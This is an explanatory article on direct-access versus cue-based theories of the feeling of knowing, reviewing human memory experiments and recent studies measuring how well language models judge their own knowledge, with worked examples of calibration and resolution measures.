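# Direct-access and cue-based theories of metamemory, in people and in language models

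## What are judgments of one's own knowledge, and how is their accuracy measured?

Metamemory is a system's monitoring and control of its own memory. A student is monitoring when she judges that she has learned a chapter, and exercising control when she stops studying because of that judgment. Psychologists have run experiments on such judgments since the 1960s. In the 2020s, machine-learning researchers began similar research on language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots.

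Someone asked which Biblical character supposedly lived 969 years may fail to recall the name and still be sure that she would recognise it in a list. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart studied this situation in an experiment that Koriat describes in *Metamemory* (1998). Participants try to recall the answer to a question. If they fail, they judge whether they would recognise it, and then take a multiple-choice test on the same question. This judgment is called a feeling of knowing, and it generally predicts the test result better than chance, though not by a wide margin.

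Now the machine version. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, wrap a factual question in the prompt "Can you answer this question correctly?" They then compare the probability that the model gives to "yes" as its next word with the probability it gives to "no":

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A J near 1 counts as a judgment that the model can answer, and a J near 0 as a judgment that it cannot. The researchers compare J with the answer the model gives. They record an illusion when the model judges that it can answer but gets the question wrong, and an omission when it judges that it cannot answer but would have been right. They call J a "functional" feeling of knowing, which means a judgment of answerability and implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

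### When people make these judgments, and what the judgments are for

The standard vocabulary comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which sorts judgments by when people make them. An ease-of-learning judgment is a learner's estimate, before studying, of how hard an item will be to learn. A judgment of learning is her prediction, during or after study, of whether she will remember an item that she can recall now. A feeling of knowing is also a prediction made during or after study, but it concerns an item that she cannot recall now. Retrospective confidence is how sure she is, after giving an answer, that it is right. The first three judgments do not correlate highly with one another, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

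The model's judgment fits this scheme imperfectly. Hart's participants had tried to answer and failed, whereas the model in the yes/no prompt has not yet written anything. The closest human counterpart may be the rapid, preliminary feeling of knowing that Nelson and Narens place before the memory search, like that of a quiz-show contestant who hits the buzzer before having the answer. People make this judgment fairly accurately, and in less time than recall takes. If a model is asked to rate an answer it has already given, the counterpart is retrospective confidence.

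Nelson and Narens also divide the system that makes the judgments into two levels. The object level handles learning and retrieval. The meta-level above it contains a model of the object level, but not the reverse. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down.

Errors in monitoring matter because control depends on monitoring. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but then recalled 49%. Koriat describes another experiment in which students won a shekel for each correct answer they volunteered and lost one for each wrong answer. They decided which answers to volunteer almost entirely by how confident they felt. They did this even on questions where their confidence barely predicted whether they were right, and on those questions they lost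 money overall.

Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers trusted what they saw through it, but a specialist in optics studies the telescope itself, including its distortions. Nelson and Narens take the specialist's approach and treat a person's report about her own memory as behaviour to explain. This approach also makes the same methods useful for studying language models, because researchers don't have to decide beforehand whether a report reflects real introspection.

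### Two theories of where the judgment comes from

Hart proposed the direct-access theory, in which a monitoring mechanism detects the memory trace (the lasting physical change that learning leaves behind) even when the person cannot retrieve the answer. In this theory, the judgment is accurate because it is based directly on the trace.

According to the cue-based theory, people use indirect cues to infer whether they know an answer, such as how familiar the question sounds, how much comes to mind when they try to answer it, or how easily it comes to mind. Their judgments are accurate only to the extent that these cues correlate with knowing the answer.

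Direct-access and cue-based theories both predict that judgments of one's own knowledge will be more accurate than chance, so a good accuracy score doesn't show which theory is right. Distinguishing them requires experiments that vary the cues independently of whether the answer is stored. Researchers still have to score the judgments in those experiments, and with a language model they must first obtain a judgment to score.

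### How to get a judgment out of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every list based on the tokens before it. The list for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. Numbers called weights determine how the layers revise the lists. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed from one question to the next, while the model computes new hidden states for each text.

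After its last layer, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called the token probability. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can lead to different answers on different runs. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the weights of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of examples. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from the model's hidden states, such as whether its coming answer will be right, without changing the model's weights.

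Researchers use five main ways of obtaining a knowledge judgment:

- They ask a yes/no question, and take either the reply or the relative probability of "yes". Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put this question in a separate context from the factual one, so that the model cannot base its judgment on an answer already on the page.
- They ask for verbal confidence, in words ("I'm not sure") or as a number ("70%").
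- They read the token probability of the answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In a variant they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true".
- They sample many answers to one question and measure how far these agree. Semantic entropy, a refinement of this, groups the answers by meaning.
- They train a probe on the hidden states.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, review this work and separate explicit methods, in which the model states its confidence, from implicit ones, in which an observer infers it from probabilities or from agreement. They compare the implicit methods to experiments with rats, which wait longer for a reward when their choice is more likely to have been correct. They consider explicit methods the real test of a model's metacognition.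 This is reasonable because a researcher's probe can predict a model's errors from information in its hidden states even if the model itself never uses that information. Steyvers and Peters also report that token probabilities tend to track correctness better than stated confidence does. They attribute part of the disagreement over whether models know their own limits to studies that measured different things.

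According to their review, feedback can bring people's overall confidence into line with their success rate, but there is no evidence that it helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Fine-tuning, by contrast, improves both in a model. The improvement carries over in part to new subjects, but not to other kinds of judgment. A model that has learned to rate a single answer gets no better at picking which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. Fine-tuning therefore looks more like it teaches skill at a particular format than a general ability to monitor one's own knowledge.

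### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers. *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (2008) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated learner, who recalls none of the items she rated 0, 20% of the items she rated 20, and so on up the scale. Computer scientists usually report the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort the judgments into bins by confidence level, compare average confidence with the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps.

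Resolution is how well the judgments separate known from unknown items, regardless of their overall level. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a woman who gets 60% of a quiz right and gives every right answer a confidence of 90% and every wrong answer 80%. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is poorly calibrated, but her confidence ratings perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones. A man who also scored 60% and said "60%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution. Resolution is more useful than calibration for deciding between direct-access and cue-based theories, because they disagree about what makes a judgment higher for one item than for another.

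A small example shows how to compute it. Suppose that a person or a model gets three questions right, with judgments of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong, with judgments of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Pair each right item with each wrong one, which makes nine pairs. The 0.9 beats all three wrong items. The 0.7 and the 0.4 each beat the 0.3 and the 0.2 and lose to the 0.8. So seven of the nine pairs are in the right order:

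AUROC = 7/9 = 0.78

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for calling a judgment "confident" changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher judgment than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so judgments unrelated to correctness give an area of 0.5.

Memory researchers more often report the Goodman-Kruskal gamma, which takes the pairs in the right order minus those in the wrong order and divides by their sum:

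gamma = (7 − 2) / (7 + 2) = 0.56

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, with chance at 0. If no pairs tie, gamma equals twice the AUROC minus one (Higham and Higham, *New improved gamma*, 2018). This relation can be used to compare an older human result with a recent machine result, but the comparison needs some care because gamma ignores tied pairs, and coarse rating scales produce many of them. In Higham and Higham's example, the same 50 invented judgments give a gamma of 0.904 with ten rating bins, 0.915 with five and 0.932 with two.

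### Yes-or-no judgments, and models that mostly say yes

Many experiments collect only a yes or a no. The hit rate is then the share of correctly answered questions that got a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions that got one. Type-2 d-prime is the distance between them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. "Type 2" means the task is to tell one's own right answers from one's wrong ones. If every judgment above 0.5 in the six-question example counts as a yes, the hit rate is 2/3, the false-alarm rate is 1/3 and d′ is 0.86. Park and colleagues regard a d′ of 0.5 as low and 1.0 as moderate.

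Counting how often the yes or no matches the outcome can be misleading, because a model that answers 90% of questions correctly can reach 90% agreement by responding yes every time, with no information about any particular question. Park and colleagues found something close to this on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Of the three commercial models they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from 2025, had the highest agreement (90.71%) and the lowest d′ (0.68). It answered 92.68% of the questions correctly, so responding yes every time would have given it higher agreement than its actual judgments did. Their figures imply that it responded yes to about 97% of the questions it got right and about 88% of those it got wrong. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had lower agreement (81.87%) but a higher d′ (0.95), the corresponding shares are about 84% and 53%.

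D-prime removes the effect of a general tendency to say yes, but only if the evidence behind right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau point out that this assumption is false for type-2 judgments. AUROC doesn't require the assumption, so it is the safer choice when graded judgments are available.

Both measures depend on how hard the questions are. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large sets of human data from two-choice tasks. AUROC and gamma both rose steeply as the task got easier. The measures that changed less divide a person's observed resolution by the resolution expected at that level of performance, but even these shifted slightly.

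Differences in accuracy make it hard to compare self-knowledge between models. Fu and colleagues report that AUROC rises from 0.519 in the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with half a billion weights, to 0.819 in the largest they tested, with 32 billion. But the share of correct answers also rises, from 20% to 68%, so some of the apparent gain in self-knowledge may just be a gain in knowledge. Steyvers and Peters raise the same objection to a study that found people and models about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, because the study did not control for accuracy.

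More accurate models do not always judge their own answers better. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, had 20 models answer questions and then choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. A model's score was the percentage of its wrong answers that it withdrew minus the percentage of its right ones. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth on this score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy but second on the score. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. A model that never withdraws an answer scores zero even if its token probabilities perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so a low score may reflect either poor monitoring or a failure to act on good monitoring.

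## Why did psychologists doubt that people read their memories directly?

A person who can't recall which planet is the largest in the solar system may still feel that she knows. It is surprising that this feeling predicts whether she will recognize the answer, because as far as she can tell, she has no information about it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, found that it did in two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. The final multiple-choice test showed that some of the answers people couldn't recall were still in memory, so a feeling of knowing could be correct.

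The trace-detecting monitor that Hart proposed as the explanation would also be useful, because retrieval is unreliable. A person who could tell which answers were in storage could keep searching for those and give up on the rest. Koriat (1994), in *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge*, describes this common view as a two-stage process, in which people first establish that the answer is stored and then try to retrieve it.

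Many researchers took up the procedure. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) list studies of children, students and older adults, with materials ranging from nonsense syllables to the names of entertainers. The judgments in such studies are far from perfect, as Koriat (1993) notes, but this is only weak evidence against a monitor. A monitor could be noisy, and the test is noisy too, because someone with no memory of the answer still picks it from four options a quarter of the time.

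People can make accurate predictions about their memory without any monitor that reads it directly. Someone who knows he has never followed cricket can correctly predict, from that alone, that he wouldn't recognise the name of Australia's wicketkeeper in 1955. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) suggests that psychologists were slow to ask what such judgments were based on because they had assumed direct access from the start.

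Yaniv and Meyer (1987) seemed to find more direct evidence that people read their memories. They asked people to decide whether strings of letters were real words. People did better on a word if it was the answer to an earlier question that they had failed to answer but felt close to answering. The failed search seemed to have left the answer partly active in memory, and the feeling of knowing seemed to reflect this. Connor, Balota and Neely (1992), in *On the Relation Between Feeling of Knowing and Lexical Decision*, replicated the result, but they also found the same pattern when the word task came a week before the questions, when no search could have activated the answers. Familiarity with the topic would explain both results. Someone who knows a lot about sailing will recognize "sextant" easily and will also feel confident about questions on navigation.

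### Changing the question and the answer separately

What psychologists needed was a way to change how familiar a question seemed while leaving the stored answer alone, and to strengthen the stored answer while leaving the question alone. They could then see which change moved the judgment. If people read the memory trace and nothing else, only the strength of the answer should matter. According to the cue-familiarity hypothesis, which Lynne Reder proposed in 1987, the judgment depends on how familiar the terms of the question are, so only the change to the question should matter. If both changes have an effect, the judgment draws on both. (The design also suits language models, since researchers can alter either the wording of a question or the stored fact.)

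Reder's early experiments covered the first half of the design. As Koriat and Levy-Sadot describe them, people judged how common various words were, and some of those words later appeared in general-knowledge questions. People were then more inclined to think they knew the answers to those questions, but were no better at recalling or recognising them.

### Arithmetic problems that only looked familiar

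Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, used arithmetic problems, which let the experimenter control which answers people had a chance to learn. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, describe the method in full. Participants saw a problem such as 23 × 14 and had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and calculating it. The deadline was meant to be too short to retrieve the answer before choosing. Participants then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they had chosen to retrieve, and 20 seconds if they had chosen to calculate. Correct retrievals earned much more than correct calculations. Problems were repeated, so people gradually learned some of the answers, and their quick choices were usually right.

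In the second experiment, people practised 18 problems over 200 trials. Half were multiplications, and half used an invented operation, written #, that took several steps of arithmetic. Sometimes a practised pair of numbers appeared with the other operation, so someone who had practised 23 × 14 might see 23 # 14. Nobody had learned the answers to these switched problems, but people chose "retrieve" for them just as often as for the practised ones. Their choices depended on how often they had seen the two numbers together.

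Schunn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have misread 23 # 14 as the old problem and begun to retrieve the old answer. Their judgment would then still rest on early retrieval of an answer, although the wrong one. To test this, the researchers showed some problems often but let people answer them on only two of every seven appearances. On the other five, the screen went blank as soon as the person had chosen, so the problems became familiar while memory for their answers stayed weak.

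The results from 20 participants went against the early-glimpse account. Among the rarely answered problems, people chose "retrieve" more often for those they had seen more times, even when the number of times they had answered them was held constant. They chose "retrieve" less often for problems they had answered more times. Seeing a problem without answering it also didn't make people faster at answering it later, although it should have if each quick choice had involved a partial retrieval.

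Another of their analyses is less convincing. Schunn and colleagues report that people were equally likely to choose "retrieve" for ordinary and for rarely answered problems once total exposure time was equal. But a trial without an answer added only about 0.6 seconds of exposure, while calculating an answer took more than seven. Problems with equal exposure time had therefore also been answered about equally often, so the comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of the answer's strength. Across all the problems, the number of times a person had answered a problem also predicted "retrieve" choices, independently of how often the person had seen it. The researchers suggest that answering a problem makes it more familiar because people process it more deeply. That may be right, but although the arithmetic experiments show an effect of familiarity, they don't rule out an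 effect of the answer's strength.

Why would anyone judge familiarity first, instead of just trying to retrieve the answer? Schunn and colleagues built a computer model of memory in which the judgment costs nothing extra. The model is a network with nodes for numbers, operations, whole problems and answers. When 23 × 14 appears, activation spreads from "23", "×" and "14" to the problems that contain them, and from there to the answers. The feeling of knowing depends on the most active problem node, before any activation has reached an answer:

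P(retrieve) = N[(A − T) / σ]

A is the activation of that node, T is the person's threshold for choosing "retrieve", σ is the amount of noise, and N converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Each operation is linked to many problems and sends little activation to any one of them, so switching the operation makes almost no difference in the model, as in the experiment. The model accounted for 85% of the variance in people's choices in the earlier experiment. A scrambled version, which kept each person's threshold but ignored which problem was on the screen, still accounted for 54%, so a good part of the fit comes from differences in how readily people chose "retrieve".

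Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. As problems became more familiar, people chose "retrieve" more often and retrieved answers more accurately. A judgment based on familiarity can be accurate because people have usually learned the answers to the problems they have seen most. The choices separated known from unknown answers very well, with an average d′ of 2.17. Brain activity on successful "retrieve" trials differed from activity on "calculate" trials within 180 to 280 milliseconds of the problem appearing.

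All of this evidence concerns a quick judgment made before any real search. Hart's monitor was meant to explain judgments made after a search had failed, and Paynter and colleagues concede that using one name for both kinds of judgment may have caused confusion. The arithmetic results are therefore compatible with a monitor that starts working only after recall fails.

### Word pairs, with familiar cues or stronger targets

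Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested judgments of this later kind. In their first two experiments, people studied pairs of words. They were then shown the first word of each pair (the cue), tried to recall the second (the target), and judged whether they would later remember the targets they had missed. To make half of the cues more familiar, the researchers had people rate them for pleasantness in an earlier task. To strengthen memory for some targets, they had people generate those words instead of reading them.

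Generating a target made people more likely to recall it but had no effect on their feelings of knowing. Rating a cue word for pleasantness raised feelings of knowing but had no effect on recall. If people read their memories directly, generating the target should have raised their feelings of knowing, and rating the cue should not have.

The results of the other two experiments were less clear. In the third, people tried to answer general-knowledge questions, and the researchers then showed them either words from the question or the answer before asking for the judgment. Both raised feelings of knowing. Schwartz and Metcalfe attributed the effect of showing the answer to problems with the experiment. They corrected these problems in the fourth, where only the words from the question had an effect.

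Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) found another way to separate the familiarity of the cue from the memorability of the target. People learned two lists of word pairs. A pair in the second list could repeat an earlier pair exactly, keep the cue word but change the target slightly, keep the cue word with an entirely new target, or be new. A repeated cue word is familiar whichever target goes with it. But repeating the whole pair should strengthen the memory, while pairing an old cue word with a new target should weaken it, because the old target interferes. In four experiments, the feeling of knowing never followed how memorable the target was. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that when people failed to recall a target, they gave higher judgments if its cue word had appeared in both lists, but repeating the targets had no such effect.

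The illusion also appears in more recent work. In *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks*, Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues (2013) ran seven experiments with the pleasantness task. In the first, people rated 180 words and were later tested on 60 pairs, 30 of which had a rated word as the cue. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average feeling of knowing was 50.8 for the cue words they had rated and 43.0 for the others.

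Familiar cue words also made people more willing to answer. In a recognition test with three options and a "don't know" response, people chose "don't know" on 29% of trials with familiar cue words and 34% of the others, averaged over the first three experiments. When Hanczakowski and colleagues removed the "don't know" response, people were right 69% of the time with familiar cue words and 68% with the others, so they didn't know more. In the fourth experiment, average confidence was 60.3 with familiar cue words and 55.4 with the others. The confidence people needed before they would answer hardly changed, which suggests that they felt surer and had not lowered their standards.

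Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, and d′ stayed about the same (1.02 with familiar cue words and 1.10 without them in the third experiment, 0.95 and 0.94 in the fourth). In the last experiment, the difference in "don't know" answers nearly disappeared when the cue word was missing from the recognition test (38% against 39%). We would expect this if people were responding to the cue word itself.

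### How strong is the evidence against the trace?

The cue effects rule out the view that people read the trace and nothing else. They don't rule out a mixture. Suppose that the judgment is a weighted sum of the familiarity of the question, F, and the strength of the stored answer, S:

judgment = a × F + b × S

Every experiment that made a question more familiar shows that a is above zero, but none of them measures b, and the dispute over direct access is about b. If b is 0.3, people have some direct access, no matter how easily a familiar word can mislead them. The case against direct access therefore rests on the experiments that changed the strength of the answer and found no effect.

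These experiments are fewer, and their results are mixed. Three of Schwartz and Metcalfe's four experiments found no effect, and they explained away the effect in the other one. Schunn and colleagues, who favour the familiarity account, call the results equivocal. The four experiments by Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim gave more consistent results. They are also better evidence because they varied how well people had learned the link between the cue word and the target. Showing someone an answer on its own makes that word easier to think of, but does little to strengthen its link to the question.

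Finding no effect is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an experiment can miss a small one. In the feeling-of-knowing experiment by Hanczakowski and colleagues, which had 26 participants, the cue effect was 7.9 points with a standard error of 1.64, so any difference below about 3.4 points would not have been statistically significant. An equally precise experiment on the strength of the answer would more often than not miss a true effect of three points, which is well under half the size of the cue effect.

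A subtler problem arises when researchers ask only about answers that people failed to recall. Suppose that people recall 30 of 100 targets they read and 50 of 100 they generated. The researchers then collect judgments on the 70 read targets and 50 generated targets that people missed. This excludes the 20 extra targets that people recalled after generating them, which were probably the ones that generation made strongest. The remaining generated targets may be only slightly stronger than the missed read targets, in which case even people who could sense a target's strength would report little difference. Hanczakowski and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a judgment on every item, recalled or not, but they didn't vary the strength of the targets.

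The cue manipulation is also flawed because it affects memory somewhat. Across the first three experiments by Hanczakowski and colleagues, people recalled 18% of targets with familiar cue words and 16% of the others. In the fourth, they recalled 11% and 6%. People also searched longer when the cue word was familiar, giving up after 4.2 seconds instead of 3.7. The differences in recall look too small to explain the rise in feelings of knowing, especially as forced recognition barely changed.

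These experiments are hard to reconcile with a large contribution from the memory trace, but they are compatible with a small one. A better test would strengthen people's memory of the answers, ask about all of them, and include enough people to detect an effect of two or three points.

Even a firm null result would not show what people base their judgments on after a failed search. Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that in one experiment by Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim, familiar cue words also led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong. The higher judgments might therefore come from the familiarity of the cue word or from the amount it brought to mind. Strengthening the correct target tests only whether people detect that target, but a person who has half-remembered three wrong answers may also feel that she knows the right one.

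## How can partial recall produce a feeling of knowing?

Someone asked to name the principality between France and Spain may fail to recall the name but feel sure that it begins with A. The letter might come from the right name (Andorra) or from a wrong one, and they have no independent way to check. In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) proposed the accessibility model, in which feelings of knowing come from fragments like this one.

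In the model, a question starts a memory search that brings up pieces of information. These may be letters or sounds from the answer, related facts, a memory of learning the answer, or associations with words in the question. The feeling of knowing depends on how much information comes up and on its intensity, such as how quickly it arrives, how vivid it is and whether it keeps coming back. It doesn't depend on whether the information is correct, because people can't perceive that directly. If nothing comes up, they feel that they don't know the answer.

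Koriat compares Hart's monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lets a user check whether a file exists without opening it. The accessibility model has no such monitor. People find out whether they are likely to know an answer only by trying to retrieve it, so errors in the search also make the feeling of knowing inaccurate.

A stronger memory can still raise the feeling of knowing in this model, because better-learned answers leave more fragments to recall. So even if strengthening people's memory for the answers raised their feelings of knowing, that wouldn't show that those feelings come from direct access.

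Blake had already studied the effect of partial recall in 1973. He had people memorise three letters and judge whether they would recognise the ones they couldn't fully recall. The share of positive judgments rose from 32% when people recalled no letters to 73% when they recalled two. But Blake made everyone report three letters, guessing if necessary, and counted only the correct ones. Koriat objected that explaining the feeling by correct letters alone is circular, because people would already have to know which of their letters were correct. To test his own model, he had to let people leave blanks, and he had to count the wrong letters too.

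### Letter strings and invented words

In Koriat's first experiment, 30 students in Israel saw strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, they spent 18 seconds naming the ink colours of words on a screen, which kept them from rehearsing the letters. They then reported as many letters as they could, rated their chances of recognising the string on a scale from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it out of eight strings. Each correct letter earned a point, but a wrong letter cancelled all the points for that trial, so students had a reason not to guess.

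The average rating was 18 when students reported no letters, and 21, 40, 64 and 88 when they reported one, two, three and four. Wrong letters contributed to this rise. When Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had higher average ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons. Recognition was worse with more wrong letters in 15 of 19 comparisons. On two trials, students reported four wrong letters because they had recalled the previous string, in the right order, and their ratings averaged 90.

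The ratings nevertheless predicted recognition, with an average gamma of 0.55, because 89% of the letters students reported were correct. When they reported more letters, they were usually reporting more correct ones, so the total was a good indication of how well they had learned the string. Monitoring can therefore be accurate without distinguishing correct letters from wrong ones, as long as most of the letters recalled are correct.

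Koriat also asked whether the students' feelings of knowing reflected anything beyond the number of letters they reported. He split the trials into those with at least three letters and those with fewer. This split alone predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.58, compared with 0.51 for the same 27 students' own ratings. The number of letters reported, whether right or wrong, therefore predicted recognition about as well as the students did. This is good evidence that the feeling needs no other source, but it doesn't prove there was none, because a noisy rating could include some information from the memory trace and still predict no better than a clean count. A stricter test would check whether the ratings still predict recognition among trials with the same number of letters.

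Correct reports got somewhat higher ratings even when the amount recalled was the same, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the model. When students reported four letters, their ratings averaged 88.6 if all four were right and 82.0 if some were wrong. With three letters, the averages were 64.8 and 55.1. Koriat's explanation is that correct letters come to mind more easily. In a second experiment, 24 students memorised five-letter strings, and he timed how long they took to start their reports. Accurate reports started sooner. Among reports of equal length, the faster ones also got higher ratings, 43.1 on average against 38.8. People could therefore use speed as a clue to correctness. But Koriat tested the link between accuracy and speed separately from the link between speed and ratings, and did not show that the effect of correctness disappears once speed is equal.

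The third experiment tested partial recall of meaning. Another 24 students learned Hebrew translations for 48 invented words that the experimenters called "Somali". When students couldn't recall a translation, they could say whether its meaning was good or bad, or abstain. They were right 67% of the time. Their feeling-of-knowing ratings averaged 50.1 after a right answer, 47.3 after a wrong one and 34.9 when they abstained, so the ratings depended much more on whether students had an impression than on whether it was right. But the ratings barely predicted recognition (61% for high ratings and 57% for low ones), so this experiment supports the model's account of where the feeling comes from but can't test its account of why the feeling is accurate.

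### Questions that bring up the wrong answer

In the letter experiments, students gave their ratings just after reporting the letters, so those who had reported many may have felt committed to a high rating. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) avoided this problem by using general-knowledge questions and using a whole group's answers to estimate how much each question brings to mind. Thirty-six students tried to answer 95 questions. For each question, Koriat calculated the share of students who offered any answer and the share of those answers that were right. For example, all six students who answered a question about Bob Dylan's original family name were right (Zimmerman), while none of the 14 who answered a question about the first Roman emperor was right (Augustus).

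If the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind, it should be accurate for questions like the one about Dylan and misleading for questions like the one about the emperor. Suppose a person is asked 100 ordinary questions and 100 deceptive ones. In each set, an answer comes to mind for 40 questions, and she predicts that she will recognise the right answer to those 40 and no others. Of the answers that come to mind, 80% are right for the ordinary questions and 20% for the deceptive ones. For each question, the recognition test offers the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. She picks the answer that came to mind, and guesses when nothing did.

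| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| An answer comes to mind; she judges "yes" | 32 of 40 right | 8 of 40 right |
| Nothing comes to mind; she judges "no" | 30 of 60 right | 30 of 60 right |
| Gamma | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.35 |

For the ordinary questions, pairing each right item that got a "yes" with each wrong item that got a "no" gives 32 × 30 = 960 pairs in the right order. Another 30 × 8 = 240 pairs are in the wrong order, so gamma is (960 − 240) / (960 + 240) = 0.60. For the deceptive questions the two counts change places. (AUROC is closer to chance because it counts the many tied pairs as half right.)

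The person uses the same rule for both sets and says "yes" equally often, but her judgments are informative about the ordinary questions and misleading about the deceptive ones. On a quiz with four ordinary questions to every deceptive one, her gamma would be 0.36, and with equal numbers it would be zero. Published figures for the accuracy of people's feelings of knowing therefore depend partly on which questions the researchers chose.

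Koriat's students showed the first half of this pattern. Gamma was 0.69 for the 52 questions that drew mostly right answers and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for the 37 that drew mostly wrong ones. When students gave these deceptive questions high ratings, averaging 94%, they recognised only about 31% of the answers, where guessing would get 25%. The difference remained when Koriat looked only at questions that a student had left unanswered, with gammas of 0.50 and −0.05. He had expected a negative correlation for the deceptive questions. He suggests that it didn't appear because the few people who know such an answer, like a former Canberra resident asked for the capital of Australia, also have a strong feeling of knowing it.

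The reversal did appear in his second experiment, in which 30 students had five seconds to rate each question and later chose between two answers. Koriat matched 37 ordinary and 37 deceptive questions on how often they had brought up an answer in the first experiment, and added 36 questions that brought up few answers of any kind. These are the results for questions that students didn't answer within the five seconds:

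| | Average rating (%) | Recognised (%) | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 73.3 | 0.31 |
| Deceptive | 76.4 | 43.9 | −0.18 |
| Few answers | 58.7 | 45.1 | 0.02 |

Students' feelings of knowing were the same for ordinary and deceptive questions, although they recognised far more of the ordinary answers. Their feelings differed greatly between deceptive questions and those with few answers, even though they recognised about the same share of the answers to each. A monitor that detects whether the correct answer is in memory should have produced the opposite pattern.

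A defender of direct access could reply that many of these students had a wrong answer in memory, as someone who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia does, and that the monitor detected it. Koriat's third experiment gives this reply some support. Its 18 students sometimes chose a wrong answer to a deceptive question they had earlier failed to answer, and in 54% of those cases they said it was the answer they had been searching for. But the reply gives up part of the appeal of Hart's monitor. A monitor that responds to any stored answer, right or wrong, predicts correct recognition only because most stored answers are right, which is Koriat's own explanation of accuracy.

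The third experiment mainly tested whether questions that bring up more answers also bring up more fragments when people can't answer. Students had 30 seconds to write down letters, numbers of syllables, similar-sounding words and any other clues. They produced an average of 0.38 clues for both ordinary and deceptive questions, and 0.17 for those that brought up few answers. These small amounts don't account for all of the difference in feelings of knowing, because students gave lower ratings to the questions that brought up few answers even when they wrote down no clues. Koriat thinks people can't list everything that comes to mind. But questions that many people try to answer may also be about more familiar things, in which case cue familiarity would explain some of the effect.

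### Combining familiarity and accessibility

Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that people rely first on how familiar the question seems, and then on how much they recall. Familiarity quickly produces an initial feeling of knowing. If the question seems familiar enough, the person searches for the answer, and the amount that comes to mind then changes the feeling. If the question seems unfamiliar, the person gives up before much can come to mind.

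Among Israeli students asked which US state Yale University is in, 42% gave an answer. They named nine different states, all wrong. Those who gave no answer put their chances of recognising the right one at 45%, but only 8% recognised it. In another group, asked about the College of William and Mary, nobody gave an answer, and people felt, correctly, that they didn't know. Both questions have the same possible answers, the US states, but apparently only the familiar name, Yale, led people to go through them.

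To test the idea, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote sets of four questions that combined a familiar or unfamiliar subject with a large or small category of possible answers. One set asked who composed the music for *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, then asked the same about a little-known ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. Composers are the large category, because people can think of many more of them than choreographers. The accessibility model predicts that a larger category raises the feeling of knowing because more names come to mind, even though there are also more wrong answers to confuse with the right one.

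Forty students answered questions from 18 such sets and rated their chances on a four-choice test, on a scale from 25 to 100. The published statistics imply these average ratings:

| | Large category | Small category |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | 55 | 43 |
| Unfamiliar subject | 34 | 32 |

As the researchers had predicted, a larger category raised ratings by about 12 points when the subject was familiar and by about 2 when it wasn't. Part of this interaction could come from the scale, because ratings for unfamiliar subjects were already close to the bottom. The interaction is harder to explain by direct access. The pattern was the same in the eight sets where nobody recalled a correct answer to any of the four questions, so the higher ratings for familiar questions with large categories probably didn't come only from people recalling slightly more correct answers to them.

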